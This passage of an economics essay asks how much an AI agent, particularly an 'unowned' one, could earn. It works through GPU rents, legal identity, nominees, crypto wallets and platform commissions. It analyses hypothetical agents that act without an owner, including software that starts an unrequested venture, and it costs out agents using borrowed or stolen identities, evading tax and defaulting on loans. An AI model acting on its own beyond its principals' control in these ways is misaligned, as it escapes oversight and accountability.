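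In a separate case, production also needs an input that nobody can make more of. Once automation has gone far enough that machines and people are interchangeable at the margin, output is

*Y = A · (K + L)^α · M^(1−α)*

*Y* is output, *K* is capital, including compute, *L* is labor, *A* is technology, and *M* is now the fixed input, such as minerals. Each unit of the fixed input earns *(1−α) · Y/M*. Korinek and Suh set *1−α* at 0.10 in their illustration, so the owners of the fixed input always receive a tenth of all income. If output grows tenfold, a ton of minerals or an acre of land earns ten times as much.

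A dollar's worth of capital earns no more than before, because people keep adding machines until the return on another one covers only its wear and the interest that savers require. If a machine loses 20 percent of its value each year and savers want 5 percent, a dollar of capital earns 25 cents a year, and 20 cents of that goes to replacing it. Capital as a whole may still receive close to 90 percent of income, but its owners have to keep paying for new machines out of that, an expense landowners don't have. Restrepo's result that nearly all income goes to compute leaves out inputs such as land.

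### GPU prices in late 2026

The GPU market currently looks more like the start of Korinek and Suh's adjustment than the end. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives two estimates of the rental price of a B200, an advanced Nvidia chip. The index company Ornn puts it at $8.92 an hour in early December 2026, up 40 percent from $6.38 three months earlier. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates a smaller rise, from $5.52 to $6.62. Zhu reported lower prices for 2024, but for an older and slower chip.

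There were also signs of oversupply. In November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of servers. A later Information article, *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, cited brokers who described AI startups that seemed to have committed to more capacity than they could use. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote that Anthropic was handing back chips and that SpaceX had cut its rental price for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, from $15.50 to about $11 an hour.

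Those reports are compatible with the indexes, because a price can be higher than in September and lower than in early November. SpaceX's new price is still above both estimates for the B200, so the cut may have brought an unusually high price closer to the market's.

New restrictions stop Chinese companies from remotely renting Nvidia's advanced chips, which explains part of the surplus. Сизов quotes an executive at Ornn, an index company, who saw a single dip when the restrictions began, and a research head at Silicon Data, another index company, who had found no effect on demand. The chief executive of a cloud company estimated that the restrictions might return about a gigawatt of computing capacity to the market, but he did not think that was enough to cause an unusual glut.

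New construction is a much larger source of supply. In *Datacenters 2027*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) count 60 gigawatts of data centers under construction worldwide and expect about 50 to be added in 2027. Part of their evidence is 40 sites in an advanced stage of construction, which alone account for more than 24 gigawatts due that year. They report that the investor Brad Gerstner expected only about 25 gigawatts in 2027, but even that is about 25 times the gigawatt that the restrictions might release.

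Data centers and chips are complements, so an owner of one needs the other. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues suggest that the shortage could move to chips as more data centers open, which would give chipmakers more power to raise prices. CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese financial news summary, describes the opposite worry that manufacturers will produce more chips than data centers can install. Some chips would then earn nothing until data centers had room for them, and owners of data centers with power connections could charge more.

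### How much of the rental price is a rent?

GPU owners do not necessarily earn an economic rent when rental prices are high, because part of the price pays for the machine. CFi.CN reports that at current prices a cloud company recovers the cost of a chip in about nine months. At Ornn's price of $8.92 an hour, nine months of continuous rental brings in about $59,000.

Suppose a machine costs that much and lasts five years. An investor who wants the money back plus 10 percent a year needs about $15,500 a year, or roughly $1.80 an hour. If electricity, staff and the building add $2 an hour, the owner earns an ordinary return by charging $3.80. The remaining $5.12 is a rent, or more precisely a quasi-rent if it lasts only until the new data centers open.

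That probably overestimates what most owners make. A cloud company that signed a long contract last year doesn't receive today's price. The calculation also ignores risk. If investors bought the machine thinking there was an even chance it would earn nothing above its running costs, they would have needed about $3.60 an hour in the good case to make the purchase worthwhile, which reduces the rent to about $3.30. And prices could fall well before the five years are up.

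Some of the rent on compute also goes to the chipmaker, before a cloud company rents out any computing time. A field that will bring in $1,000 a year forever sells for about $20,000 when interest is 5 percent. The buyer receives the $1,000 each year but earns only an ordinary return, because the seller has already collected the value of the future rent. Similarly, if Nvidia can charge cloud companies most of what they expect to earn from its chips, the cloud companies earn something closer to an ordinary return.

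Nvidia appears to capture a lot of the gain. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending October 25, 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Its gross margin was 74.8 percent. At that margin, a chip that sells for $40,000 costs about $10,000 to produce. Operating income, which also subtracts spending on research, sales and administration, was $77.5 billion, or 67 percent of revenue. Net income was $65.3 billion.

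Scarcity accounts for only part of what Nvidia earns. Some of the gain rewards years of risky investment in chip design, and some comes from having few competitors, which could keep Nvidia's prices high even if factories had spare capacity. Nvidia also bears some of the risk of its customers' purchases. According to CFi.CN, it has promised up to $118 billion in guarantees to support its cloud customers, so it could have to give back part of its earnings if rental prices collapsed.

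Nvidia's commitments to pay for supply rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's securities filing. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71 or 72 percent in the next quarter, but that change is too small to show whether the scarcity is ending.

### Customers and the companies that sell AI

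Users of AI have gained too. Companies charge for AI by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) reports that token prices fell during 2026 while GPU rental prices rose. He attributes the fall to cheaper open models, which anyone can download and run, and to a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. He thinks the AI industry now charges less than its costs as a result, and that the gap is growing.

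That conclusion also depends on how many tokens a GPU produces in an hour. If token prices fall by half and the rental price rises by 40 percent, a seller is no worse off if each machine produces 2.8 times as many tokens. In the first two rows of the table with 600 GPUs, the price of a job likewise falls from $15 to $9 while a machine's earnings rise from $15 to $18, and nobody sells at a loss. So the two price trends are consistent with companies losing money, but they don't prove it.

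*Unit economics vs. the singularity*, an essay by thomaaaskirk, argues that customers can switch to another AI model by changing one setting, so prices will approach the cost of compute whenever rivals offer something comparable. The essay cites an estimate that Anthropic had a gross margin of 70 percent on compute. At that margin, work that uses $2 of compute sells for about $6.67. The essay compares AI companies to sellers of electricity and oil, many of which make profits of about 3 percent. A company with a better model can avoid this fall in margins only until rivals catch up.

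If the margin shrinks, the difference goes to customers unless compute is scarce enough for its owners to capture it by raising prices. Customers already seem to be spending more cautiously. The lead economist at the payments company Ramp told Phillips that businesses can get a lot of work done with fairly cheap models, and that the companies using AI the most are slowing their spending the fastest.

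Phillips points out that investors care about how many dollars people spend on AI, not how many tokens they use. Spending is also what matters in Song's model. Usage has surged while growth in spending has slowed. But spending has not fallen, so the condition under which AI would raise rents on land and other scarce things has apparently not been met.

For now, the hardware figures fit the example with a limited number of GPUs and Song's case of binding capacity. Despite the unsold servers, a machine-hour costs $6 to $9, which doesn't fit Garicano's glut. The rush to build fits Korinek and Suh's model, but three months of rising prices can't show whether the rent will disappear once the new capacity arrives. None of these figures measures what the owners of land, minerals or power connections earn, so they don't test the model's long-run prediction.

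An unowned agent faces the same two price trends as the companies selling AI, but has no investors to cover its losses. Suppose it rented a B200 in September at Ornn's price of $6.38 an hour and earned $7 an hour, keeping 62 cents. Once the rent reaches $8.92, it loses $1.92 an hour, even if it still earns $7. A collapse in GPU prices would help it only briefly, because its competitors could rent cheaper machines too and would soon lower their prices.

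## What does it cost an agent to have no legal identity or bank account?

Even if an agent can afford to rent a GPU, cloud companies usually want a customer they can bill and, if necessary, sue. The agent also needs an account its own customers can pay into. An agent with an owner uses the owner's name and account, but an unowned agent has to find a substitute, such as a human who lends a name, a company controlled by software, or a cryptocurrency wallet.

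### What the law allows

AI is property under current US law, according to *Operational Agency* (2026), so an agent cannot own money, make an enforceable contract or go to court. It also cannot open a bank account in its own name, because banks have to verify who their customers are. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) explains that such rules tie each transaction to an identifiable person so that authorities can detect fraud and money laundering.

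It is less settled whether an agent can run a company. Fagan notes that Delaware and other US states require every director of a corporation to be human. Limited liability companies (LLCs) are more flexible. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could form one, bind it by contract to follow a piece of software, and then withdraw. A model LLC statute provides for dissolution after 90 days without members, but Fagan thinks this may not be mandatory. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, reports that Lynn LoPucki wants to prevent software-run companies because they would help people evade responsibility. No jurisdiction has passed a law specifically against them. If one survived a court challenge, the company would own the money and the agent would only control it.

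Some US states have ruled out personhood for AI in advance. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts 12 states where legislators have introduced bills to do this since 2022. Four have become law, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Tennessee's, which FastDemocracy lists as law since April 2026, excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the definition of "person" in the state's code. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed such a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

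These four laws change little for now, since AI systems had no rights to lose. AI Frontiers expects them mainly to prevent judges from recognizing AI as a person later. The laws also don't address whether AI systems can run a corporation, which is already a legal person.

As introduced, the Ohio General Assembly's pending *H. B. No. 469* would settle that question by barring AI from owning or controlling property, financial accounts or digital assets, and from serving as a company's officer, director or manager. Everything an AI system generates would belong to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation", so the agent would get nothing. The developer and the operator may be different people, and the bill doesn't specify which of them would own the output.

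### Who owns what an abandoned agent earns?

Fagan works through this question by continuing the story of Parent, Inc., whose patent-searching software starts a venture that nobody asked for. The software, which he calls Orphan AI, sets up Orphan, Inc. and sells medical diagnostic software based on inventions that Parent doesn't know about. Orphan AI could not legally form a company today, so Fagan supposes that the law has changed to allow it.

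Parent would still collect the money. The diagnostic software depends entirely on Parent's intellectual property, so Parent could recover the value of its use. Parent could also claim Orphan, Inc. itself under accession, an old doctrine that gives a new thing to the owner of whatever it is most closely connected to. For example, the owner of a cow owns its calf, and the owner of a deposit owns the interest. When two people's inputs are combined in one product, the product belongs to whoever supplied the more valuable input. Fagan finds this last rule the hardest to avoid. Orphan AI did the searching and selling, but it could have done neither if Parent had not built it.

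A court could weigh the contributions in Orphan's favor. Fagan cites the philosopher David Hume, who suggested that one part of a compound might count for more because it is more separate and independent. But Fagan favors Parent on economic grounds. Parent and Orphan would run the same code, so they would use the inventions equally well, but Parent decides how much to invest in such software and will invest less if it can't keep the proceeds. Fagan rejects splitting the profits for the same reason.

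That argument is weaker when the maker has lost track of the AI. In Fagan's example, an AI is worth 100 and costs 91 to build. A maker who expects a 10 percent chance of losing it values it at only 90 and doesn't build it. But a maker who never considered losing it builds it anyway, so promising to return a lost AI's earnings would not have changed the decision.

If nobody can trace an AI to its maker, Fagan would decide who owns it by where it runs. An AI on a server that only one firm uses would belong to that firm. An AI on a public cloud would belong to the first person to gain access to it and take control, much as a wild animal belongs to the hunter who catches it. Amazon would not own an AI just because it was running on Amazon's machines. If catching an AI cost more than the AI was worth, a government or charity could offer a bounty.

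An unowned agent could lose its savings to anyone who finds it. If it has $50,000 and there is a 2 percent chance each month that someone takes control of it, its expected loss is $1,000 a month. Saving more also gives people more reason to look for it.

Having no legal identity could also save an agent money. Fagan worries that unowned software would escape tax and undercut competitors that pay it. Where competition is strong, escaping a profit tax gives little advantage, because competitors that only break even owe nothing. Escaping a sales tax is worth more. If a job costs $2 to do and the tax is 10 percent, taxed agents have to charge $2.20 to break even, and an untaxed agent can keep up to 20 cents until other untaxed agents undercut it.

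### Proposals to give agents a legal identity

People who propose legal identities for AI agents mostly want someone to hold responsible when an agent does harm. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares these identities with earlier ways of registering people and firms. Governments registered people to tax them, and ancient Athenians had to register as citizens before they could own land or enforce contracts in court. A modern firm has to register with a state to sue and be sued there, which makes others willing to sign contracts with it, but no such system exists for AI agents.

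Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to give agents a legal identity. A law could require every agent to have a registered human or company that is legally responsible for all its actions. This would need new liability rules, because courts rarely hold people responsible for things they could not foresee or prevent, and someone who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" will not foresee a lot of what it does. Alternatively, agents could become legal persons, as corporations did. An agent could then sue and be sued, but it would need assets of its own that a court could seize.

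A human who takes legal responsibility for an agent bears a risk and will want payment for it. An agent that takes responsibility for itself has to hold a reserve it can't spend. If capital costs 10 percent a year, a $100,000 reserve costs about $830 a month.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues for a limited form of personhood. It treats personhood as a set of rights and duties that a society can grant or impose separately, so an AI could be liable for damages without being able to vote. The main example is an agent that pays its own server costs and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, the victim has nobody to sue. Maritime law addresses a similar problem, because shipowners are often far away or hidden behind shell companies. A court can arrest the ship itself and, if the owner doesn't appear, sell it to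 pay the claim. The paper suggests that a court could seize an agent's operating funds in the same way.

Leibo and colleagues also consider requiring every agent to have a human sponsor, but expect this to fail often. Sponsors die or hide their identity, and those who can be found may argue that they did not control what the agent did. For agents that do have a sponsor, they borrow from Roman law. A slave owner could give a slave a separate fund to trade with, called a *peculium*, and the owner's liability was limited to the size of the fund. An agent could have money in escrow, or insurance, to cover the damage it might cause.

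Registration is harder to enforce when agents can be copied, because an agent that loses its registration could start a copy and register that. Leibo and colleagues discuss requiring a deposit that the agent forfeits if it breaks the rules, and letting others seize the assets of agents that have lost their registration. A deposit would add to the cost of running an agent, and if every competitor had to make one, customers would cover that cost through higher prices.

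Two more detailed proposals would leave humans as the owners. Arbel and colleagues propose an "A-corp", a company run by AI systems. The company could hold property, sign contracts and go to court, and its human owners would be publicly recorded. Brensing proposes that AI systems run operating companies inside holding companies that humans control, and describes a pilot in development with EU limited companies. Both proposals would make it easier for an agent to rent GPUs and collect payments, but the profits would belong to the company and ultimately to its human owners.

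### What a nominee can charge

Without such reforms, an unowned agent that needs a legal identity has to borrow one from a nominee, a person or company that holds accounts, assets or contracts in its own name for someone else. Every adult has a legal identity, but a particular agent may know only one person willing to lend theirs.

Suppose an agent would clear $3,000 a month with a bank account and nothing without one. If only one nominee is available to hold the account for it, that nominee can demand nearly all of the money, because the agent is still better off with $50 than with nothing. If many people offer the same service, they undercut each other until the fee covers only their risk and trouble.

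Suppose also that each month there is a 1 percent chance the authorities discover the arrangement and fine the nominee $100,000. The expected cost is 0.01 × $100,000 = $1,000 a month, so a nominee who understands the risk will not accept less. If the work takes five hours a month and the nominee values their time at $40 an hour, the fee comes to $1,200 and the agent keeps $1,800.

Most people would probably want more, because a 1 percent monthly risk adds up to about 11 percent over a year, many could not pay $100,000, and some would also risk prison.

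A fixed monthly fee burdens small agents most. For an agent that rents one GPU, the table divides the minimum fee, excluding paperwork, by the roughly 730 hours in a month.

| Monthly chance of a penalty | Penalty | Minimum monthly fee | Added cost per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $10 | $0.01 |
| 0.1% | $100,000 | $100 | $0.14 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $1,000 | $1.37 |
| 5% | $100,000 | $5,000 | $6.85 |

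With a $1,000 fee and a GPU that rents for $2 an hour, the agent's costs are $3.37 an hour. A competitor whose owner can lawfully use his own name pays $2. If competition pushes the price of an hour's work down to $2, the agent with the nominee loses $1.37 an hour. For an operation with 100 GPUs, the same fee would add about a cent per GPU-hour, although moving that much money through one account would probably raise the chance of discovery.

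Legal personhood would remove only part of this cost. An agent with its own legal identity would avoid the $100,000 if it is a fine for lending a name, but would have to pay it directly if it is compensation for harm the agent does to others. If every agent saved this money, competition would pass the saving on to customers.

The nominee legally owns the account, so he could also keep the balance, and the agent can't sue. If his fee only just covers his risk and trouble, he loses nothing by taking the money and leaving. To prevent this, the agent has to pay him enough extra that continuing is worth at least as much to him as the balance. Suppose each month of delay makes a payment worth 2 percent less to the nominee, because of the wait and the chance that the arrangement ends. An extra $200 a month is then worth about $10,000 to him, enough to protect a balance of about that size. So nominees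 may earn somewhat more than their costs even when they compete.

A willing nominee is of little use if the bank blocks the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that banks have begun to block outside AI agents from customers' accounts, even when the agents are acting for the customer. A former head of AI at Morgan Stanley explained that banks have no agreed standards for verifying an agent, checking what the customer authorized, or deciding who is liable for mistakes. Until they do, a bank that admits agents may be able to charge more than a nominee could, because there are far fewer banks than adults who could act as nominees. A common standard would probably involve identifying the customer behind each agent, which would help agents that have owners and hinder those that don't.

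### What people have earned by lending their names

Foreign workers who can't legally take American jobs have also paid to use other people's identities. In November 2025, the US Justice Department announced guilty pleas over two schemes that placed North Korean IT workers at American companies. In a Georgia case, employers paid about $1.28 million in salaries. Three men who lent their identities received about 5 percent of that, with at least $51,000 going to one and roughly $4,500 and $3,500 to the others. In a Florida case, a man whose company supplied the workers to employers received about $89,000 out of $943,000, or 9 percent.

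These shares look more like what competing nominees would charge than what a lone nominee would. They also suggest that some of the men underestimated the risk. At $1,000 a month, $3,500 would pay for less than four months of that risk. But prosecutors have figures only for the people they catch, and more careful nominees may charge more.

Even a small fee for using someone else's legal identity can take a large share of an agent's surplus. An agent that spends $95 of every $100 it earns on compute would lose its whole surplus to a fee of 5 percent of revenue, while a programmer who gave up 5 percent of a salary would still have most of it left. Using a stolen identity would avoid the fee, but the agent could lose the account as soon as the identity's owner noticed.

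### Can a wallet replace a bank?

In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) argues that agents can use cryptocurrency to do without banks and nominees. A wallet needs only a pair of cryptographic keys, which software can generate without identity documents. The agent could receive payments in its wallet and use them to bid for GPUs that their owners list on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that no single company controls.

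Xu would also replace legal contracts with smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. A customer deposits the payment with the program, the agent submits proof that it has finished the job, and the program releases the money. Blockchains can also handle very small payments. Xu puts a typical minimum card fee at 30 cents plus a percentage, which rules out charging a tenth of a cent for a single request to a model. A supplier can partly avoid this problem without a blockchain by billing many requests together.

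A crypto wallet could eliminate the nominee's fee if all the agent's customers and suppliers were willing to use cryptocurrency. If its customers pay in dollars or its cloud provider requires dollars, someone has to convert between dollars and cryptocurrency, and the agent will probably need an account again.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that a wallet does not make an agent autonomous. A wallet lets an agent pay without human approval of each transaction, but agents can already do this through conventional financial systems. The people who run the agent's server can also still shut the agent down.

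Controlling a wallet is also different from owning its contents. If a thief copies the keys and moves the money, a human victim can sue to get it back, but an agent can't. Ohio's bill covers digital assets, so the person responsible for an agent could claim its wallet. If Fagan's rule for untraceable AI extended to an agent's money, whoever captured the agent would get the wallet too.

The lack of access to courts also matters to customers. A smart contract can check the proof of a computation, but it can't easily tell whether an agent reviewing a lease missed an important clause. Suppose such a mistake costs the customer $50, and agents with owners make that mistake in 1 percent of jobs. Compensating customers costs the owners an average of 50 cents a job, so they charge $2.50 for work that uses $2 of compute. Customers might expect an agent that nobody can sue to fail in 3 percent of jobs,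 because it has less reason to be careful. Without compensation, they would lose an average of $1.50 a job, so they would hire it only if it charged less than $1. A good reputation could narrow this gap, but the agent would have to work at a loss to earn one.

A wallet doesn't provide credit either. An agent that rents a B200 at December's price of $8.92 an hour and gets paid at the end of the month needs about $6,500 before it starts. Hanson's copied lawyer could borrow the money for her computer and repay it from her wages, assuming the lender could make her pay. Xu acknowledges that agents with no assets would get no credit under traditional lending, and proposes that they stake their reputation instead. The blockchain would record each agent's performance, and a default would damage that record.

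How much an agent could borrow this way depends on how much its reputation is worth to it. If a good record lets it make a profit of $10 a month, and it discounts future profit by 2 percent a month, the record is worth about $500. It would gain by defaulting on any larger loan, especially if it could start again under a new identity. An agent that only breaks even has no future profit to lose, so a lender who understood this would not lend to it.

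## How much goes to whoever controls access to customers?

An agent with a GPU and a working wallet earns nothing until a customer finds it. When something gets cheap to produce, more sellers offer it, but customers don't get more time to compare them. Suppose each customer who wants a contract reviewed looks at ten offers before choosing. If the number of agents on the market grows from 20 to 2,000, each agent goes from appearing in half of all searches to appearing in one out of 200.

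Limited attention also weakens the competition that pushed the price of a contract review down to $2. Suppose the ten agents at the top of the list charge $8. Others would do the job for $2, but the customer never sees their offers. Each hidden agent would pay almost $6 a job to take one of the top ten places. If the company that runs the list sells those places, it collects most of the extra $6, much as GPU owners collect the agents' surplus when machines are scarce.

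Customers also can't tell in advance which agent will miss a clause, so they rely on records of past work. Because AI makes fake reviews easy to write, records that are hard to fake become more valuable. On a marketplace, the marketplace usually controls the account that holds an agent's record. If good ratings let an agent charge 50 cents more per job and it does 2,000 jobs a year, losing the account costs it $1,000 a year. The marketplace could raise the agent's fees by nearly that much before the agent would gain by leaving.

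### What a platform can charge

A platform can take a commission on each sale or charge for prominent placement, and it can shut out anyone who tries to avoid paying. Suppose customers can reach the contract-reviewing agents only through one platform, which has no costs of its own. GPUs still rent for $2 an hour, and anyone can still start another agent.

| Commission | Price of a job | Jobs per hour | Platform collects, per hour | Customers' gain, per hour |
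|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.00 | 1,900 | $0 | $18,050 |
| 15% | $2.35 | 1,865 | about $660 | about $17,390 |
| 30% | $2.86 | 1,814 | about $1,560 | about $16,460 |
| 83% | $11.50 | 950 | $9,025 | about $4,510 |

The agents break even in every row, because the price rises until it covers both the GPU and the commission. An 83 percent commission limits the number of agents to 950, and the platform collects the $9,025 an hour that the agents could have kept by limiting their own numbers.

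Real platforms charge much less than 83 percent, partly because sellers and customers have other places to go. These were the published US rates at some large marketplaces in late 2025:

| Marketplace | Main commission | Exceptions and extra charges |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's App Store | 30% | 15% for developers earning up to $1 million a year there, and for subscriptions after the first year |
| Google Play | 30% | 15% on a developer's first $1 million each year, and on subscriptions |
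| Amazon, for outside sellers | 15% in many categories | 8% for some electronics; storage and delivery cost extra |
| Fiverr, for freelance work | 20% | Buyers pay a separate service fee |
| Etsy, for crafts | 6.5% | Listing and payment fees cost extra |

App stores are under pressure to lower their fees. In November 2025, Google proposed to settle a lawsuit by the game company Epic by capping its fee at 9 or 20 percent, depending on the purchase.

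Only part of a commission is a rent, because the platform also has to process payments, handle refunds, check sellers' identities and attract customers. But an agent has to cover the whole commission. At 15 percent, a new agent that relies on a marketplace because it has no following must charge $2.35 to break even on a job that uses $2 of compute. A company whose customers come straight to its own website can charge $2.20 for the same job and keep 20 cents.

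### Why inventors often lose the profit

David Teece's *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) explains why the company that invents a product often earns less from it than its imitators do. One of his cases is the CT scanner, which the British company EMI introduced to the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed a lot of training and servicing, which EMI was poorly prepared to provide. Competitors such as General Electric already had experience selling medical equipment to hospitals. EMI lost its lead within six years and left the scanner business within eight.

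Teece argued that who profits from an invention depends on how easily others can copy it and on who owns the complementary assets needed to sell it, such as manufacturing, distribution and servicing. If patents or secrecy prevent copying, the inventor has time to acquire these assets. If copying is easy, the profit tends to go to companies that already own them, unless imitators can quickly get equivalents. General-purpose equipment that anyone can buy or rent gives its owner little advantage.

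AI agents that anyone can copy are an extreme case of easy imitation. Teece's argument implies that the owner of an app store or a trusted marketplace would then have the advantage, because a rival would need years to assemble the same customers. But if ten equally popular stores competed for sellers, their commissions would fall toward the cost of running a store, leaving little profit. Teece advised some innovators to buy or build the assets they lacked, but an unowned agent that breaks even has no money to do so.

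### More code but no more downloads

Software is a good place to look for a shortage of customers, because AI has made it much cheaper to write. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared the output of each developer who adopted an AI tool with that of a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

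Developers who used the full range of tools, including agents that work unsupervised, produced about 17 times as many lines of code as before and made 180 percent more commits (saved bundles of changes). But they worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases, the packaged versions that people can install.

Demirer and colleagues attribute this pattern to the human work between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing changes and deciding when a product is ready. Their model combines the output of each stage with the effort at the next stage:

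*gain at the next stage = [θ · A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ*

*A* is the factor by which output rises at the earlier stage, *θ* measures how much the next stage depends on that output, and *σ* measures how easily the output can replace human effort. The estimate of *σ* is 0.25, so *ρ* is −3. If *θ* is one half and output at the earlier stage rises 2.8-fold, the next stage produces 24 percent more. Even unlimited output from the earlier stage would raise that gain to only 26 percent if people put in the same effort.

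The drop from 180 percent to 30 percent is weak evidence about access to customers, because it happens before a customer could see the product. It suggests that reviewers' time is scarce, and that shortage could ease if AI does more of the reviewing.

Better evidence on customers comes from a study of new apps on Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps rose sharply on Apple's and Chrome's stores, less on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise on any of the four. If a store gets 30 percent more new apps and their total use stays the same, the average new app gets about 23 percent less use. A larger share of new apps also failed to find even a modest audience.

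That could mean that good apps can't get noticed, which would favor whoever controls the rankings, or that the additional apps are bad. Demirer and colleagues say they can't tell which from their data. They cite research by Reimers and Waldfogel, which found that AI tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell. That finding gives some support to the second explanation. A store could test the two explanations by giving randomly chosen new apps a prominent place and seeing whether people keep using them.

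The study measures use, not commissions or advertising, so neither explanation would show that platforms earn more. It also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, which doesn't need a storefront.

### The delegation gap

A platform's power also depends on whether its customers may have an AI agent act for them. A shopper may log in to an account, compare products and place an order, but existing rules on account ownership and on moving data between services don't settle whether an agent may do these things for the shopper. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) calls this the delegation gap.

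Zhang and Xu propose a limited right to delegate. The agent would act in the user's name and could do only what the user may already do, and the user could withdraw the delegation at any time. The right would not let an agent open its own account or copy a platform's data at will.

They compare three rules. One gives the platform a veto over agents, another gives users an unconditional right to employ them, and the third gives legal protection only to agents that meet certain standards. Their model uses the Shapley value, a formula that pays each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join.

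Suppose a shopping agent creates a gain of $12. If the platform has a veto, the gain requires the user, the agent's provider and the platform to cooperate, so each gets $4. If instead the law protects delegation, and the user and provider can obtain $9 without the platform, the platform gets $1 and the other two get $5.50 each. If adapting the agent to the platform costs its provider $5 per purchase, the provider will do it only when the law protects delegation.

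The provider's $5.50 also depends on no other agent being as good. If many agents were interchangeable, users could demand most of that money.

An unconditional right of access has drawbacks too. An agent might overload a site or expose other people's data, and its provider wouldn't bear all of the harm. Zhang and Xu therefore favor protecting agents that pass checks on authorization, security and record-keeping. They think platforms have a stronger case for control in private messaging than in shopping, because a messaging agent reads what other people wrote.

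An unowned agent would gain little from such a right. If it passed the checks, it could shop for a customer who authorized it, but it would have no right to sell for itself on the platform.

### Amazon and Perplexity

In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop from a user's Amazon account. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Amazon alleged that Perplexity disguised the software as a human shopper. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that threatened Amazon's advertising and upselling.

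A federal judge granted Amazon an injunction on March 9, 2026. The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused it about a week later (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026) and threw it out on August 4.

The August ruling depended on how Comet works, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The browser runs on the shopper's computer. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but those servers never connect to Amazon's. The main US hacking law punishes accessing a computer without authorization. The court treated the assistant as a tool and held that the shopper is the one accessing Amazon. On September 10 it rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop Comet, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

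The appeal concerned only hacking laws, so it did not settle whether a retailer's terms of service can forbid customers from using an agent. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, in which it now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. As of late September, the case was back before the lower court.

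Amazon had also just begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said must respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

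Amazon probably has advertising revenue at stake as well as security. A shopper who sends Comet to Amazon still buys there, so an outside seller still pays Amazon's commission. But SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested that Amazon could lose tens of billions of dollars in advertising, because targeted ads don't work if no human looks at them.

### When the buyer has an agent too

Shopping agents could therefore weaken platforms even if nobody builds a better store. In the contract-review example, the agents at the top of the list could charge $8 because the customer read only ten offers. A buyer's agent can read all 2,000 and pick one at $2, if it can judge their quality. Nobody would then pay $6 for a place at the top. Brands would also lose some of their advantage, since people often pay extra for a familiar name to avoid researching the alternatives. The savings would go to buyers, and the selling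 agents would still break even.

Agents that trade directly with each other might not need a store. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, two personal assistants try to book the same vacation rental, and one pays the other to give way. In the second, a robot pays a nearby robot to do a task for it.

A third agent in the robot example sells information about where the other robots are, which helps the second robot decide whether the offered price is fair. If only one agent had that information, it could charge for it much as a marketplace charges for access to buyers. If several had it, competition would lower the fee. Agents trading without a store would need a way to know whom to trust, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest credentials that other agents can verify. An unowned agent might have trouble getting them.

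Established platforms can also offer their own shopping agents. Amazon began building AI suggestions into its search bar by default in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). A platform that loses advertising revenue could try to recover it by raising commissions, but sellers with other ways to reach buyers might leave.

Companies that provide AI assistants could become gatekeepers too. Modern Retail (2025) reported that ChatGPT was handling about 50 million shopping queries a day when Amazon blocked more of OpenAI's crawlers, which are programs that collect information from websites. If most buyers relied on two or three assistants, sellers might have to pay those companies to be recommended. How much the companies could charge would depend on how easily users can switch. Switching to another AI model may only require changing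 one setting, but a shopper might hesitate to leave an assistant that has learned their preferences over several years.

*Amazon's fight with Meta* (Bishop, 2026) raises the more basic question of whether shoppers want agents to buy for them. If they mostly don't, platforms will keep much of their power over sellers. If they do, a new seller could win its first customers by charging less, without buying advertising. But those customers' agents could find a cheaper copy of its product just as easily.

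## What happens where software already competes for money?

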